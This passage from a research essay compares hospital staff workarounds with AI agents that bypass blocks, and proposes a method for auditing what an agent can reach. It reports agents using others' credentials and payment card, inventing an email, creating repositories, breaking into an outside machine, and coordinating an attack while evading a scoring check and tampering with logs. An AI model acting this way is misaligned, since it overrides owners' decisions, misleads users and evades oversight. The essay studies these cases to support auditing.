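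| Attributes | Whether it leads to other workarounds, is avoidable, is foreseen by the user, and has become routine | Whether the user is aware of it, whether colleagues share it, whether it uses paper, computer or speech, and whether management has approved it |
| Who is affected | Patient, professional, organisation | No new groups, but a recommendation to score how many people or units it affects |
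| Impact | Patient safety, effectiveness and efficiency of care | Privacy and security, data quality, money, legal compliance and workload |

The analyst also scores each impact as favourable, unfavourable or neutral, and as immediate or delayed. For example, a shortcut may save a doctor two minutes today but reduce data quality next month. These scores make SEWA useful for comparing workarounds that a hospital already knows about.

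Blijleven and colleagues describe the revised framework as theoretically validated, meaning that other studies reported most of the same reasons, attributes and impacts. They found no support outside their own hospital for two of the original reasons: a need for more or less specific data than the record allowed, and historical data that nobody had moved to the new system. They say the framework still needs practical validation and a way to decide which workarounds to deal with first.

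Even a thorough study of a single site may miss some reasons. In the first study, the researchers stopped collecting data only when they thought they were learning nothing new, and they had found 15 reasons. Seven more turned up at other hospitals, bringing the total to 22.

### Does the chain predict the form?

Alter's theory fits the known cases partly because Alter kept revising it until it did, as the paper acknowledges. Many of the original accounts were also too brief to confirm that every step took place. The search found no workarounds that people had considered and rejected, which is a serious gap because a theory of choice should distinguish the options people take from the ones they reject.

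Savage and colleagues call the workarounds described in their intensive-care interviews "highly idiosyncratic", both between hospitals and between nurses. Nurses at one hospital had many ways of dealing with slow pharmacy orders, and often did not share them with colleagues on the same unit. An auditor who knew the goal, the block and the available resources still could not have predicted what a particular nurse would do.

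It would still have ruled some things out, such as paper orders in the Dutch hospital that no longer accepted them. So the chain can produce a shortlist of forms a workaround could take, and an auditor can shorten it by finding out what people are able to use. Choosing one from the shortlist requires information about habits, knowledge and local customs, which usually comes from watching people.

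*A Workaround Design System for Anticipating, Designing, and/or Preventing Workarounds* (Alter, 2015) proposes a procedure for writing such a shortlist. Designers first summarise the work on one page, including who does it, for whom, and with what information and technology. They then go through a checklist of common obstacles, such as unnecessary authorisations, built-in delays and excessive interruptions. For each obstacle, they look for plausible workarounds using a second checklist of common ones: skipping a step, breaking a rule, using different information, or having somebody else do the job.

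A further checklist contains workarounds that researchers have seen in several industries. Staff share a password when logging in separately is too cumbersome, or enter a vague reason when a system requires one before showing them data. If payments above 5,000 euros trigger an alarm, staff split a payment of 6,000 euros into two of 3,000. The designers then consider whether each workaround would get the job done, whether managers would notice, and how it would affect the worker and other departments, and they change the design if necessary.

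The procedure is sensible, but the 2015 paper only proposes it, with building and testing a prototype as the next step. Alter also accepts that nobody can anticipate every workaround. In a fair test, designers would write their list before anyone observed the work. Researchers would then count how many of the observed workarounds were on the list, and how many listed workarounds nobody used. The second count matters because a long enough list will include almost anything. The hazard analysis by Koppel and colleagues comes closest to such a test, though its team included users of the system.

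For people, then, the chain is best at predicting where workarounds will arise, less good at predicting why, and worst at predicting what form they will take. Researchers can usually give a convincing reason for a workaround once they have seen it, but several reasons often fit equally well.

### The same chain in an AI agent

In a 2014 paper, Alter raised the open question of when software might be able to design and perform workarounds by itself. AI agents now do this, so here is the chain again with an invented example. A company asks an agent to update a customer's address. The approved update tool returns an error, but the agent also has a general tool that can run any command on the customer database.

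The goal comes from the user's request, and the agent's persistence comes largely from training. Developers often train agents on tasks that end with an automatic check, and reward the runs that pass. An honest report that the update tool is broken gets no reward unless the scoring was designed to give credit for it. Like a nurse's commitment to the patient, this training makes the agent much more likely to finish than to stop, whether or not the agent feels any pressure.

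Like the nurse, a blocked agent sees only the problem in front of it. The nurse without linen knew that the cupboard was empty but not what had gone wrong in the supply chain. An agent may see an error message without learning that the database team has frozen all changes while moving the records to a new system. A nurse can also look around the ward or overhear a colleague, whereas an agent has only its instructions, its tools' output, and what it learned in training.

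An agent may be better equipped than a member of staff to find a substitute. Its knowledge of tools comes largely from text, including manuals, program code and forum posts, so it can write a working database command for a company it has never encountered. But it may not know that the approved tool also sends the new address to the billing department. Alter's point about understanding the reason for a procedure applies strongly here, since a company's reasons for its own rules are rarely published.

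Agents differ most from people in how they weigh effort and risk. An agent doesn't get tired, has no professional licence to lose and doesn't worry about looking incompetent. Some workarounds should therefore become rarer. Nurses skip slow scans at the end of a long evening, but an agent can repeat a tedious approved step a thousand times. Other workarounds may become more common, because an agent can try 20 substitutes in the time a nurse takes to walk to the next ward. Only its training, its instructions or the limits on its tools can hold it back.

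Hospital staff may not want to reveal workarounds because managers could hold them accountable for breaking the rules, as Blijleven, Koelemeijer and Jaspers (2017) explain in *Exploring Workarounds Related to Electronic Health Record System Usage*. In a survey of pharmacists by Savage and colleagues, 32% said they had told nobody about their workaround. Once an AI agent acts, its auditor has an advantage over hospital researchers, because the agent's harness can record every tool call whether or not the agent mentions it. The auditor can see from the record that the agent ran a database command, but still has to work out which checks the command bypassed.

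Workarounds also recur for different reasons in people and agents. A nurse develops a habit over weeks, and it may or may not spread to colleagues. An agent without long-term memory can't carry a habit from one run to the next, but thousands of copies of the same model can have the same disposition from the first day. If the model uses the database command in 1% of runs where the update tool fails, 10,000 such runs will produce about 100 unapproved changes. The copies won't all behave identically, because their instructions, tools and inputs differ and the model's output is partly random.

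This uniformity may make the form of an agent's workarounds easier to predict than the form of a nurse's. Savage and colleagues studied 58 people, each with their own experience and habits. An auditor can run one model many times on the same task and count the workarounds it uses.

Tucker and Edmondson's feedback loop partly carries over to agents. A successful workaround can still hide the fault that made it necessary, even though agents don't become exhausted or take satisfaction in coping. The address is correct and the user is happy, so nobody repairs the update tool. If the developer later trains the model on runs that users rated as successful, every copy of the model may become more likely to use the workaround.

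### Whether the comparison misleads

There is a good case against using research on clinicians to understand agents. Alter describes workarounds as fundamentally about people's ability to make choices. Tucker and Edmondson explain the nurses' behaviour by their sense of responsibility, pride in coping and exhaustion. If agents have none of these, most of that explanation doesn't apply to them. An auditor who relied on it might expect agents to use fewer workarounds at quiet times, as nurses do when they have fewer patients, although quiet times make no difference to agents.

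The comparison can also make an agent's behaviour look more benign than it is. A nurse who skips a scan to give an urgent drug usually knows the rule, the patient and the risk. An agent that bypasses a check may not adequately understand what the check was for, or training may have taught it to produce whatever passes an automatic test rather than pursue the user's goal. Informed judgement, poor understanding and training to pass tests could all lead to the same result and the same gap in the records, but they call for different remedies.

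*Conceptualizing Workarounds* (Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk, 2019) found that studies of people had not always used "workaround" for the same kind of behaviour, and it questions whether some of their theoretical conclusions are valid. Nobody has checked whether those conclusions also apply to software.

Defenders of the comparison can reply that it needs only similar blocks and similar substitutes, not similar minds. Whatever her motives, a nurse without linen can only take it from somewhere that has it. A copied wristband barcode produces a match whether a person or a robot scans it. These are facts about the workplace, so an auditor should look for missing channels and for whatever else could do the same job. That advice applies to any worker that keeps pursuing a goal after a block.

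The reply is persuasive about where to look for workarounds but weaker on how often they will happen, because it rests on the assumption that the agent will keep going when blocked. Only testing the agent can establish that, and hospital percentages can't replace the test. The available substitutes also depend more on the worker's knowledge than the reply suggests. Two workers with the same database tool have different options if only one can write the command. An auditor who asks staff what they would do in the agent's place may therefore get a list that is too short.

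Experiments could show how far the reply holds. If blocks and substitutes matter most, removing a substitute should change the form of an agent's workaround, as the ban on paper orders apparently did in the Dutch hospital. Giving the agent a reviewer who answers quickly should make workarounds rarer, as the pharmacist on the unit seems to have done. If an agent keeps bypassing a check when help is available and easy to use, its training is probably the cause, and research on nurses won't help much to fix it.

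## What agents did when a tool, a permission or an exit was missing

In 2026, AI companies and outside investigators published several cases in which an agent was blocked and found another way to continue. For each case, an auditor can ask what the agent had to do, which channel it lacked, what it used instead and what happened. The auditor can also ask whether a list of the resources the agent could reach, written beforehand, would have included the substitute. Nobody published such a list for any of these agents, so that last question can only be answered in hindsight.

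### A missing search tool, login or payment card

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic let its staff use late versions of the model and asked them to report anything surprising. They sent in hundreds of observations, and the *System Card* (2026), which describes how the company tested the model, includes several in which the agent lacked something it needed.

In one case, the agent had to search Anthropic's internal knowledge base but had no tool to do it. It found an access token for Slack, a workplace messaging service, on the computer it was running on. It used the token to send a question to a Slack bot that answers questions about the knowledge base. The message went into a public channel from the user's account.

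Somebody had deliberately given the agent broad permissions on that computer, so it was probably entitled to read anything stored there, but not necessarily to post publicly under the user's name.

This workaround was easier to foresee than most. A search of the computer for stored credentials would have revealed the route, though the tool inventory would not. An auditor who then asked what else could answer questions about the knowledge base would very likely have thought of a bot built for that purpose.

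Another agent had to open a pull request on GitHub, which is a proposal to merge changes into shared code, but it was not logged in. Instead of asking the user to log in, it searched an internal system and found an access token that somebody had left there by mistake. Anthropic reports that the agent knew the token belonged to a different user and used it anyway. GitHub attributes actions taken with a token to the token's owner, so the records would name somebody who had nothing to do with the request.

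This substitute is harder to foresee because a stranger's misplaced token would not appear on a list of the user's own permissions or a list of what the agent's designers had set up. An auditor would have to search every system the agent can search.

A third agent used a feature of an internal tool in a way the tool clearly did not support. It had to turn on a setting whose name warned that anyone who used it for anything but its intended purpose would be fired. Like the alerts in a barcode system, the warning did not block the action.

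Some other incidents that staff reported were not workarounds. One agent thought a program it had started was broken, and shut down everything the user was running on that system. Another destroyed a user's earlier changes to some code. These agents misjudged how far to go, as did the coding agents that Qu and colleagues asked to tidy a folder.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, used a colleague's payment card during training. The agent had to buy a ticket and could find no card assigned to it, but it could reach the colleague's. It wrote in its reasoning that using the card without clear authorisation might be financial misuse, then went ahead on the grounds that it was in a sandbox (a closed test environment). The website and the purchase were simulated, so nobody lost money. But an agent that relies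 on this justification would spend someone's real money if it mistook a live website for a simulated one.

### Emails and repositories that did not exist

Anthropic also deliberately made some tasks impossible and recorded whether Opus 4.6 got around the problem without asking for approval. The agent worked through a graphical interface, as a person does with a mouse and keyboard.

Anthropic found that when the agent was asked to forward an email that was not in the inbox, it sometimes wrote the email itself, using invented information, and sent it. When told to tag an issue (a bug report or request) in a code repository that did not exist, the agent created the repository and an issue in it, then tagged the issue. It also frequently got around broken web pages by other technical means, although its instructions allowed only the graphical interface.

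The repository is mostly a nuisance. If the user had mistyped the name of an existing repository, there is now a second, nearly empty one, and the issue they cared about still has no tag. The email is worse because the recipient has no reason to doubt it. Both agents made a replacement for what was missing, while the agents with the borrowed tokens got what they needed from somewhere else.

A list of reachable resources would have shown that one agent could send email and the other could create repositories. The list would not have looked alarming, since an agent must be able to send email to forward it. The workarounds also used made-up text, which any language model can always produce and which no such list includes. An auditor should therefore ask what an agent could create to fill a gap, as well as what it could find.

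Opus 4.6 worked around problems in these tests more often than earlier models did, and unlike them, it kept doing so when its instructions discouraged it. But the testers also planted obvious opportunities to cheat, such as credentials for getting past a login page, and Opus 4.6 was slightly less likely than its predecessor to take them. An auditor who tests only with obvious opportunities could conclude that Opus 4.6 is the more careful model.

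In all these cases a channel was absent or broken, but agents have also got around channels that denied them access. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and others that evaded limits on their own tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. According to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026), a news story about the disclosures, the company calls most of the behaviour "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

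A fee is much clearer than a time-out because it shows that the owner of the data has decided who may have it. An agent that evades the fee is overriding that decision. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders cannot tell whether a list would have included the routes the agents used.

### An abort command that failed

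In January 2026, an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 (a version saved partway through training) took part in a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret piece of data. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

The agent accidentally made its target unreachable, so it could no longer complete the task. It recognised this and tried to abort, but the abort command failed because of a fault in the harness. It tried to give up seven more times during the rest of the run.

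Anthropic reports that the agent first tried to reach the target by permitted means. When these failed, it explored its surroundings, found the internet connection and got into a machine belonging to a party outside the exercise. There it gained administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and read one person's personal information. The run ended only when the agent used up its allowance of text. Anthropic discovered the incident months later and notified the affected party.

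This is the clearest published case of a missing channel leading to harm. A working abort command would have ended the run before the agent entered anyone else's system.

The fault explains why the agent was still running, but not why it broke into somebody else's machine. It could have used the rest of its allowance to repeat that the target was gone. In 87% of the reasoning passages that Anthropic examined, the agent treated the machines it was attacking as part of the exercise. In about 1%, it said they might belong to somebody unrelated, and it never questioned whether it had permission.

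The exercise made that mistake easier because breaking into machines was the approved activity and the instructions did not define which machines were in scope. For a bookkeeping agent whose stop command failed, attacking a stranger's computer would be a much bigger departure from its assigned work.

An auditor who copied the list of reachable resources from the exercise's documentation would have wrongly recorded that the agent had no internet access. To find the error, the auditor would have had to try connecting to an outside address from the agent's machine. Running the abort command once would have shown that it was faulty too. The auditor could not have listed the outside party by name, but an auditor who knew about both faults could have predicted that an agent with an impossible task would keep going and might act outside the exercise.

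### A package store used as a message board

The largest case took place at OpenAI in July 2026. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at the company investigating it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their investigation.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must attack a program through one specified flaw. The instructions stated that an agent using any other method would fail. An estimated 30% to 40% of the programs could not be exploited through the specified flaw. ExploitGym's designers had not intended this. It can be hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is usable.

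OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the agents all installed software from the same package store. Many of them, usually ones with impossible tasks, searched the store for a way to cheat and noticed other agents' activity there. The permission they needed to install software also let them leave short messages that others could read.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and some agents tampered with the records of their own actions.

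The first message was a request for help from an agent that had nobody else to ask. The nurses Tucker and Edmondson watched also often turned to people they were close to. In both settings, the people responsible for the fault did not hear about it. Only other agents were reading the message, so nobody at ExploitGym could use it to repair a broken task.

Within hours, the agents had worked out the answers to their tasks by an unintended method. They had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that a scoring program would read their records and reject such answers. Much of what followed was an effort to get around this check. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have had full marks by submitting the answers. An auditor who listed only the real obstacles would have missed the one the agents perceived.

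### Why the agents did not tell anyone

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that what they or others were doing was outside the task. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 records for any agent that had considered alerting a human to the hacking and cheating. They found between three and six, and none of those agents alerted a human.

The reasons varied. One agent noticed exposed credentials and decided that reporting them was not its task. Another asked itself whether it could notify somebody and answered, "No user." There was indeed no person in the conversation, but the agents also didn't look for another way to report. Some posted their concerns on the message board and treated the other agents as a suitable authority.

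The board sometimes worked as a channel for asking permission. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, using an account it had no right to use, and first asked the board for consent. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent did not send the email. This agent asked for permission when it had somewhere to ask and accepted a refusal, but that does not show that a channel to a human would have worked as well. The agents on the board shared the aim of beating the scoring program, and a human would have refused far more of their requests.

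Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read most of it. Those agents made errors that the researchers did not catch for some time, and the same model had taken part in the incident. The count of three to six could therefore be somewhat low, and the reasons come from an AI's summary of a handful of cases. The finding that almost no agent considered telling a human is more secure, because only a great many missed examples would overturn it.

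### Whether anyone could have predicted the message board

The tool inventory would probably have described the package store as a place to get software. A list of reachable resources would also have had to record that agents could write to the store and that they all used the same one. An auditor who knew this could have foreseen that agents might exchange messages, but it would have been much harder to foresee that hundreds of them would organise an attack.

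By July, OpenAI had enough evidence to predict, without a theory, that agents would use the store to exchange messages. They had done so in June, and had also found a way to gain administrator access to it. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI worked on the weakness that had allowed this access and switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the old messages. It restarted the experiments on 7 July, and by the following afternoon agents were leaving messages there again.

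The agent that started the main board a few hours later did not know about those messages and found the same substitute by itself. This fits the prediction from Tucker and Edmondson's feedback loop that the next workaround will occur in the same place as the last. It also suggests that the form of an agent's workaround can be quite predictable when many copies of one model face the same block with the same resources. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a single unreleased research model.

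What the model learned in training may explain some of the repetition. OpenAI disclosed that agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and one of its researchers said the company had trained agents to collaborate in some cases. If training taught the model to look for other agents, a different model with the same package store might never have started a board.

### The cases side by side

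| Goal | Missing channel | Substitute | Result | What a list of reachable resources would have shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search an internal knowledge base | No search tool | A Slack token on the same computer | A public message from the user's account | The token, if the auditor had searched the computer for credentials |
| Open a pull request | No login | Another user's misplaced token | The agent acted under another person's credentials | The token, but only after a search of other internal systems |
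| Buy a ticket (simulated) | No payment card assigned | A colleague's card | An unauthorised purchase, with no real loss | The card |
| Forward an email (test) | The email did not exist | An invented email | A message with false content | Permission to send email, which the task required anyway |
| Tag an issue (test) | The repository did not exist | A new repository and issue | A tag on an issue nobody had raised | Permission to create repositories |
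| Retrieve data in a security exercise | The target was unreachable and the abort command failed | An open internet connection | Entry to an outside party's system | The connection, if the auditor had tested for it |
| Attack a program through one specified flaw | Often no valid solution, and no user to tell | A shared package store | 70,000 messages and files, and a joint attack | A store that every agent could write to |

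In all seven cases, an auditor would have had to look beyond the tool inventory or ask what else an ordinary permission allowed. An auditor who did so could easily have found the Slack token, the colleague's card and the package store. But a list of resources is almost no help in predicting the invented email.

### Which cases resemble clinicians' workarounds

The agents that borrowed the two tokens and the colleague's card behaved most like clinicians, such as the nurses who took linen from another unit or borrowed another patient's drug. In each case the worker is trying to do what the requester wanted, and something nearby can replace the missing item. The remedies are also similar, and include supplying the missing item or locking away what people keep borrowing.

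The agent's case differs from the nurses' in two ways. A nurse who borrows a drug has to explain the missing dose, but the owner of the GitHub token might never have found out. The agent also had someone to ask and didn't, whereas nurses with a pharmacist on their unit usually asked. An auditor should worry more about an agent that ignores an available person than about one that has nobody to ask.

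Score-seeking better explains the invented email. The email to be forwarded did not exist, so the agent did not reach the user's goal by another route. It sent a message that would look like success to anyone who checked only that one had gone out. The message did not give the recipient useful information either, because the agent had made its contents up. This habit may plausibly come from training. Anthropic found that some computer-use tasks in the training of Mythos 5 were impossible to solve because of design flaws, and that the model sometimes fabricated data to complete them. Mythos 5 is a later model, so this finding can only suggest what happened with Opus 4.6.

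Anthropic attributes the incidents in its security exercises partly to recklessness, which it defines as a propensity to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. Recklessness fits the failed abort better than score-seeking does, because an agent seeking a high score is unlikely to have tried to give up eight times. Largely because of those attempts, Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about three others in the same assessment. That is reasonable as a judgement of the agent's aims, but the outside party was affected regardless of them.

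The message board incident has several explanations. It began with a request for help, which any blocked worker might make, but the agents' later aims had much more to do with their scores. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest period, and it labeled 97 as seeking information about the scoring program or access to it. The researchers did not have time to check these labels in detail. Anthropic's simulation of the incident also suggests a link to scoring, because none of its released models attacked, while a version that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit scoring flaws often did.

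Score-seeking does not explain everything the agents did. Some risked failing their own tasks to collect information that could only help others. Many of these agents believed they had already ruined their chance of passing, so they may have thought they had little to lose. But an agent interested only in its own score would have had no reason to collect the information.

Like hospital clinicians, the agents also picked up workarounds from their peers. One agent that joined the attack acknowledged that it was out of scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents on the board had been in contact for a few hours or days at most, so the habit spread much faster than it does on a ward.

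### How the published cases were selected

This section includes only cases that someone noticed and that a company published or let outsiders publish, so they are not a random sample. Most involve Anthropic's models, but that may only reflect how much Anthropic publishes.

These cases underrepresent both quiet workarounds and agents that stop when blocked. Dramatic incidents get investigated, but nobody has a reason to look into a workaround that delivers the right result without drawing attention. The Slack message was at least visible in a public channel. An agent that reports a block and stops is just as unlikely to become a case study. Anthropic's staff found Opus 4.6 about as trustworthy overall as the model before it, despite the incidents they reported.

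A company can also fail to find incidents in its own records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of security exercises and missed the failed abort, because it left out a set of runs that also had internet access. It later searched about 481 million records and found no further incidents as severe as the four it already knew about. This result is reassuring about break-ins, but Anthropic began that search by looking for signs of internet access, so it was unlikely to find a borrowed card or an invented email.

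Few of the reports give the figures needed to calculate a rate. Anthropic ran an automated monitor over about a tenth of Opus 4.6's actions in internal coding work, but reported only that it had found "occasional" incidents. One exception is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs (21%) by the UK's AI Security Institute. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the model's usual safeguards against hacking. Office agents work under very different conditions, so this rate can't be used to estimate how often they would get around a block.

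## How to predict workarounds from what an agent can reach

Nobody published a list of what those agents could reach before they ran, but an auditor can write one for the next agent. The work has five steps:

1. List the agent's goals and the needs that will arise on the way.
2. Mark each need that has no working sanctioned channel.
3. Record what every tool and reachable resource requires, what it reads, what it changes and whose authority it uses.
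4. Search for sequences of calls that would meet the need by another route.
5. Rank those sequences.

The first two steps resemble the checklists that Alter proposed for workplaces. The next two come from automated planning, in which a program searches for a series of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. The auditor removes the approved way of doing a job and looks at the ways that remain, whereas a planner normally looks for a good one.

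### From goals to needs without a channel

An agent's instructions usually include its goal but not everything it will need. For example, an agent that prepares hospital discharge summaries needs the patient's drug list, a follow-up date, and someone who can resolve contradictions in the chart. The auditor finds these needs by going through the task and asking at each step what the agent would need if that step failed. The agent also needs permission, help and a way to give up, which process documents are more likely to omit than data.

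The auditor then tries each channel instead of trusting the documentation, because a stop command may exist but not work, as in Anthropic's security exercise. A need also counts as unmet if the agent is likely to believe the channel is closed. OpenAI's agents worked hard to evade a check on their records that apparently nobody was running.

### What each tool requires and changes

Tool descriptions leave out much of what the auditor has to know. Babu and Iyer (2026) point out in *Contract2Tool* that a standard description explains how to call a tool, but not what must be true before the call or what will change after it. They add this information in a short "contract" for each tool. The format goes back to STRIPS, an early planning system that represented every action by its preconditions and effects. For example, a tool that updates a calendar requires an event's identifier and produces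 a changed event.

For an audit, the contract should also name the account the tool acts through. In *Your Agent Has a Side Door*, Greenberg (2026) recommends starting from an action, such as sending email, listing every route to it, and noting whose identity each route would present to the mail service. An approved email tool may act as an application with narrow permissions, while a script or a logged-in browser acts as the user, with all the user's permissions.

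Writing contracts for hundreds of tools is slow, so Babu and Iyer had language models write them. They tested the contracts on 102 tasks with 100 invented tools, using a filter that shows an agent only the tool it needs next. Agents completed 98% of the tasks with contracts that a model had written from documentation and records of past calls, and 99% with the correct contracts.

That is encouraging, but the test scored contracts on whether they identified the intended next tool, and workarounds often depend on effects that nobody intended. Babu and Iyer's method also describes every effect in a vocabulary fixed in advance. The contract for an appointment tool would list the appointment it creates, but probably not the appointment's title or the fact that a doctor will read it. The auditor should therefore note every field that accepts free text, everyone who will see the result, and any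 notification or log entry the tool creates.

### Searching for routes and ranking them

Checking tools one at a time misses harm that comes from combining them. *ToolGuardian* (2026) gives the example of a tool that reads database records and another that updates a project on GitHub. Each is acceptable alone, but an agent that uses them in that order can copy confidential records outside the company.

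*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proves the general point with two effects, a and b. Each is harmless alone, but a followed by b is forbidden. Suppose a control only checks the current effect against a fixed list of permitted ones. When it checks b, it has the same information whether or not a came first, so it must either allow the forbidden sequence or block b even when b is harmless.

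The auditor can search backwards from the unmet need, finding every tool whose effects could satisfy it, then every tool that could supply what those tools require, and so on until reaching something the agent can do at once. GitHub Next describes three ways agents get themselves unstuck, which can guide this search. An agent can resubmit a rejected request in a different form, look for a missing item somewhere else, or find what it needs inside an error message and carry on as though the call had succeeded. The invented email in Anthropic's tests suggests a fourth way, which is to make a replacement for whatever is missing.

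Three criteria help rank the routes by likelihood. An agent is more likely to take a route with few steps, because it has fewer chances to fail. It is also more likely to take a route whose effect is close to that of the missing channel, because that route meets more of the need. For example, a reply from a different doctor is a closer substitute than a web page. Finally, a route is more likely if the agent can easily see it, for instance because the tool is in its list at the start rather than in a folder it has no reason to open.

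The fourth criterion, likely harm, measures how much a route matters but not how likely an agent is to take it. The auditor should record it in its own column, because combining the two scores would put an unlikely but dangerous route in the middle of the list, next to a likely but harmless one.

The ranking is a hypothesis. All the criteria are plausible, but nobody has shown how well they predict what agents do or how much weight each should get.

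### A discharge agent with seven tools

Suppose a hospital's agent prepares discharge summaries in the evening. One patient's chart lists a blood thinner at two different doses. Only the on-call doctor may choose between them, but the agent can't reach the doctor or hand the summary back unfinished. To protect the patient, the doctor must choose the dose before the patient leaves.

The auditor first records the agent's seven tools.

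| Tool | Requires | Reads or changes | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read chart | A record number | Reads the patient's record | The agent's own account |
| Write note | A record number | Adds text that clinicians can read | The agent's own account |
| Message patient | A phone number from the chart | Sends a text message | The hospital's name |
| Book appointment | A clinician's name and a free slot | Adds an entry with a title to the clinician's calendar | The discharge clerk's account |
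| Store file | A file name | Adds a document to the ward's shared folder | The ward's account |
| Fetch web page | An address | Reads public pages and the hospital's staff rota | The hospital's network |
| Draft order | A drug, a dose and a record number | Adds an unsigned order, with a comment field, to the doctors' queue | The agent's own account, then the doctor who signs |

An agent with seven tools can make 399 different sequences of up to three calls (7 single calls, 49 ordered pairs and 343 ordered triples). The auditor can narrow these down with a few simple rules.

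Any route that affects the patient or reaches the doctor must end with a call that leaves something another person can read. Five of the seven tools do this, and 285 sequences end with one of them. The auditor then keeps only sequences in which every earlier call gathers information, by reading the chart or fetching a web page, and no call is repeated. That leaves 5 single calls, 10 pairs and 10 triples. The order of the two lookups doesn't matter, so the 10 triples become 5, for a total of 20 sequences.

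The auditor then reads through the 20 and asks how the agent could use each one to work around the missing answer. Many are variants of one another, so the table gives a short list of workarounds, in the order the auditor might expect to see them.

| Workaround | Calls | What replaces the doctor's decision | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the question in a chart note | 1 | A reply, if a doctor opens the record in time | Nobody reads the question before the patient leaves |
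| Put one of the two doses in the summary as though it were settled | 1 | The agent's guess | A wrong dose, with no sign that anyone was unsure |
| Draft an order for one dose, with the question in the comment | 1 | A signature | The doctor signs without reading the comment |
| Ask the patient which dose they take | 1 | The patient's memory | A wrong dose |
| Look up the usual dose online and put it in the summary | 2 | General advice | A dose that is wrong for this patient |
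| Find the doctor's name on the rota and book an appointment with the question as its title | 2 | A reply, if the doctor checks the calendar | A false booking, and clinical details in a calendar |
| Save the question as a file in the ward's folder | 1 | A reply, if somebody opens the file | Nobody finds the question |

The chart note ranks first because it takes one call, uses a tool meant for text that clinicians read, and could produce the doctor's actual decision. The appointment title ranks lower because the agent must first find out who is on call and then notice that a minor field can hold a message. The file also takes one call, but it ranks last because nobody has a reason to look for it. Dutch clinicians used a workaround similar to the appointment title when they typed messages into the discharge criteria field because colleagues were sure to see it.

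The first two rows use the same call. A note can hold a question for the doctor or a guess that looks like the doctor's decision, and only the guess breaks the protective condition. So an auditor cannot tell a harmless workaround from a dangerous one by the tool names. The search also misses omissions, such as leaving the blood thinner off the summary, because they add no call, so the auditor has to list them by hand.

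Pruning can also remove workarounds that an agent might use. The second rule discarded every route with two writing calls, including one in which the agent saves a long explanation as a file and then books an appointment whose title points to it. A careful auditor would keep the discarded routes, so that if the agent later uses one, the auditor can tell which rule was wrong.

### A tool that runs scripts

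Now suppose the hospital adds an eighth tool, which runs any script the agent writes. The number of sequences rises only to 584, but that figure is almost meaningless because a single call can contain an entire program. A script might open an email program, search a drive for the doctors' phone numbers, or connect to the paging system, if the account it runs under allows this.

Greenberg retells a story from a conference talk by Michael Forrester of the consultancy Accenture. An employee wanted an agent to send email, but the company had not given it an email tool, so the agent wrote a script that sent the message through the employee's copy of Outlook. The anecdote is second-hand but unsurprising, and a list built from the agent's named tools would have missed this route.

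Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that no list of an agent's possible workarounds can be complete once the agent can run arbitrary programs. Their proof uses an agent that runs a harmless program and then, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent will run the dangerous program requires knowing whether the harmless one finishes. No method can determine this for every program, a limit known as the halting problem. So no method can predict, for every agent and input, whether the agent will run something dangerous.

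Real computers have limited memory and time. Franco and Gershenson show that with such limits the question can be answered in principle, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for solving problems of that kind.

These results concern methods that must work for every agent. An auditor can still predict that a discharge agent with a scripting tool may look for the hospital's email program, but has to accept either gaps in the list or entries the agent could never use. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which an analysis that includes every forbidden effect a tool might attempt will also flag some harmless tools.

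The longer list is better for an audit, and describing its entries coarsely keeps it manageable. The auditor lists what the script's account can affect instead of imagining scripts. This covers the servers the account can connect to, the files it can open and the passwords or tokens it can read. "Reach a doctor by email" is then one entry, however many scripts could do it.

Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, made such an inventory for a commercial coding agent. The agent had 143 tools. At the start of a session 43 were visible, and the other 100 appeared only after the agent searched for more. Takashita sorted the tools by ten kinds of effect, such as writing a file or reaching a person, and found that the agent could produce all ten with the first 43.

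Takashita then worked out whether an agent could still achieve each effect if it lost every named tool for that effect and kept only the one that runs commands. Five of the ten effects would still be possible, including reaching the network and changing a code repository. The other five, including reaching a person and publishing something, would not, because the command tool had no credentials for them.

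This was one session with one agent, which classified its own tools from their descriptions. But the finding about credentials fits the incident in which an agent found a Slack token on its computer. A command tool that cannot message anyone may gain that ability later if somebody leaves a token where the tool can read it. Searching for stored credentials is therefore at least as important as listing the tools.

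### Asking experts

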